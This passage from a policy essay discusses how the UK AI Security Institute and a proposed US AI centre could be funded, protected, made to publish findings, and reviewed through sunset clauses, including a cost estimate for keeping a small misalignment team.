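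- writing test methods and standards, and checking private testers
- analysing incident reports
- retesting each new generation of models for misalignment

The government has already asked AISI for some of this. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

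Cavanaugh and Camilleri would go further and have AISI help build a British AI testing industry, which would be worth nearly £20bn a year by 2030, according to one government estimate. This might win AISI the kind of local support that saved NIST's manufacturing centres. But AISI would then be promoting the firms whose work it should be judging, a mild version of the conflict that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. It could instead publish methods and tools that any firm can use, and leave promotion to the business department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. They do not want it to become a research funder, and NIST's trouble over grants to companies suggests that they are right.

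AISI also needs allies in Parliament, but it has not always treated members accordingly. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee studying AI and the workforce complained that its request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when members would be away. An institute that is constantly in the news can survive annoying a committee, but in a quiet period those members might be among the few people in politics who remember what it does.

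### Protecting the findings

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress has little hope of protecting the head of an American AI institute from dismissal. It could still require the institute to publish its results, or to give them to committees of both houses. Parliament has more freedom. In 2011 it gave the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, a legal duty to report on the public finances. It could give AISI a similar duty for AI.

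Publication currently depends partly on the prime minister's goodwill. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote their letter of 29 November to Burnham, and AISI published it the next day because he asked it to. A prime minister who found the same warning embarrassing could have kept it private.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than it was for battery powder in 1953, when outside scientists could check the bureau's data. Publishing detailed results on how a model helps with a biological weapon would be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for officials. They want the rules in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit. Outsiders would still have to take some ratings on trust, so a few independent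 scientists with security clearance should be able to see the evidence for those ratings.

### Two objections

People who see misalignment as the greatest danger may object that preparing for quiet years takes effort away from it. The Straits Times reports that AISI's directors, though very unsure, believe AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. If they are right, moving ten specialists from misalignment to the reliability of office software would be a serious mistake. A broad remit would also make it easier for a minister to drop misalignment without closing the institute.

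This is a good argument against starting many new programmes now, but a much weaker one against changing AISI's legal position. Lawyers and officials would do most of that work, and guaranteed access to models would help the misalignment researchers straight away. Waiting is also risky, since Congress passed the main drug and aviation laws while the disasters were still fresh. Parliament could also name misalignment among AISI's duties and require a yearly report on it. A broader remit does not have to push misalignment out. After ministers had given AISI a focus on security, Kyle, the minister responsible, still told Parliament in a 2025 letter about the institute that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

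An institute should usually shrink once the main danger it works on has passed. The Civil Aeronautics Board shows how much an agency can cost the public by staying open, and an institute that invented work for its staff would deserve to lose its budget. In the funding example, spending should fall from £60m to about £45m unless other useful work has grown.

But it would be hard to know that the danger had passed, and a government that dispersed its experts would need years to replace them. It might therefore keep a small misalignment team as insurance. Suppose the team costs £15m a year and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the danger becomes serious again. The team is worth its cost if having it ready would then prevent at least

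£15m ÷ 0.02 = £750m

of harm. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, it would have to prevent £15bn. Both sums are small beside the catastrophes that led governments to set up the institutes. They are less small beside the part of the harm that one team could realistically prevent, so the argument supports keeping a core of good people much better than it supports keeping everyone.

### Review dates set in law

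A legislature can make sure somebody asks these questions by writing an expiry date into the law. The House bill seems to contain one. According to PRIA, a bill-summary service, the section on the US centre would end five years after it became law. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, the centre's legal basis would expire early in 2032, several months before its authorised funding ended.

Expiry dates work fairly well for the FDA's fees because drug companies need the renewal and lobby for it. No company would have its business held up if the AI centre's section of the law expired in a quiet year, so Congress could close the centre by not getting to the renewal. Congress let even the FAA's taxes lapse in 2011.

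A compulsory review would be safer if the institute continued unchanged unless the legislature voted otherwise. An outside auditor, such as the GAO or Britain's National Audit Office, could check whether developers already knew what the testers had recently found. It could also compare the models the institute tested with those it did not, including open models.

Five years is a reasonable interval for deciding whether an institute should exist, but the institute would have to revise its tests every few months. Even at the slower doubling time of eight months, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone would grow about 180-fold in five years. The law should also allow an early review after a serious incident, or after a safety technique has held up through several generations of models.
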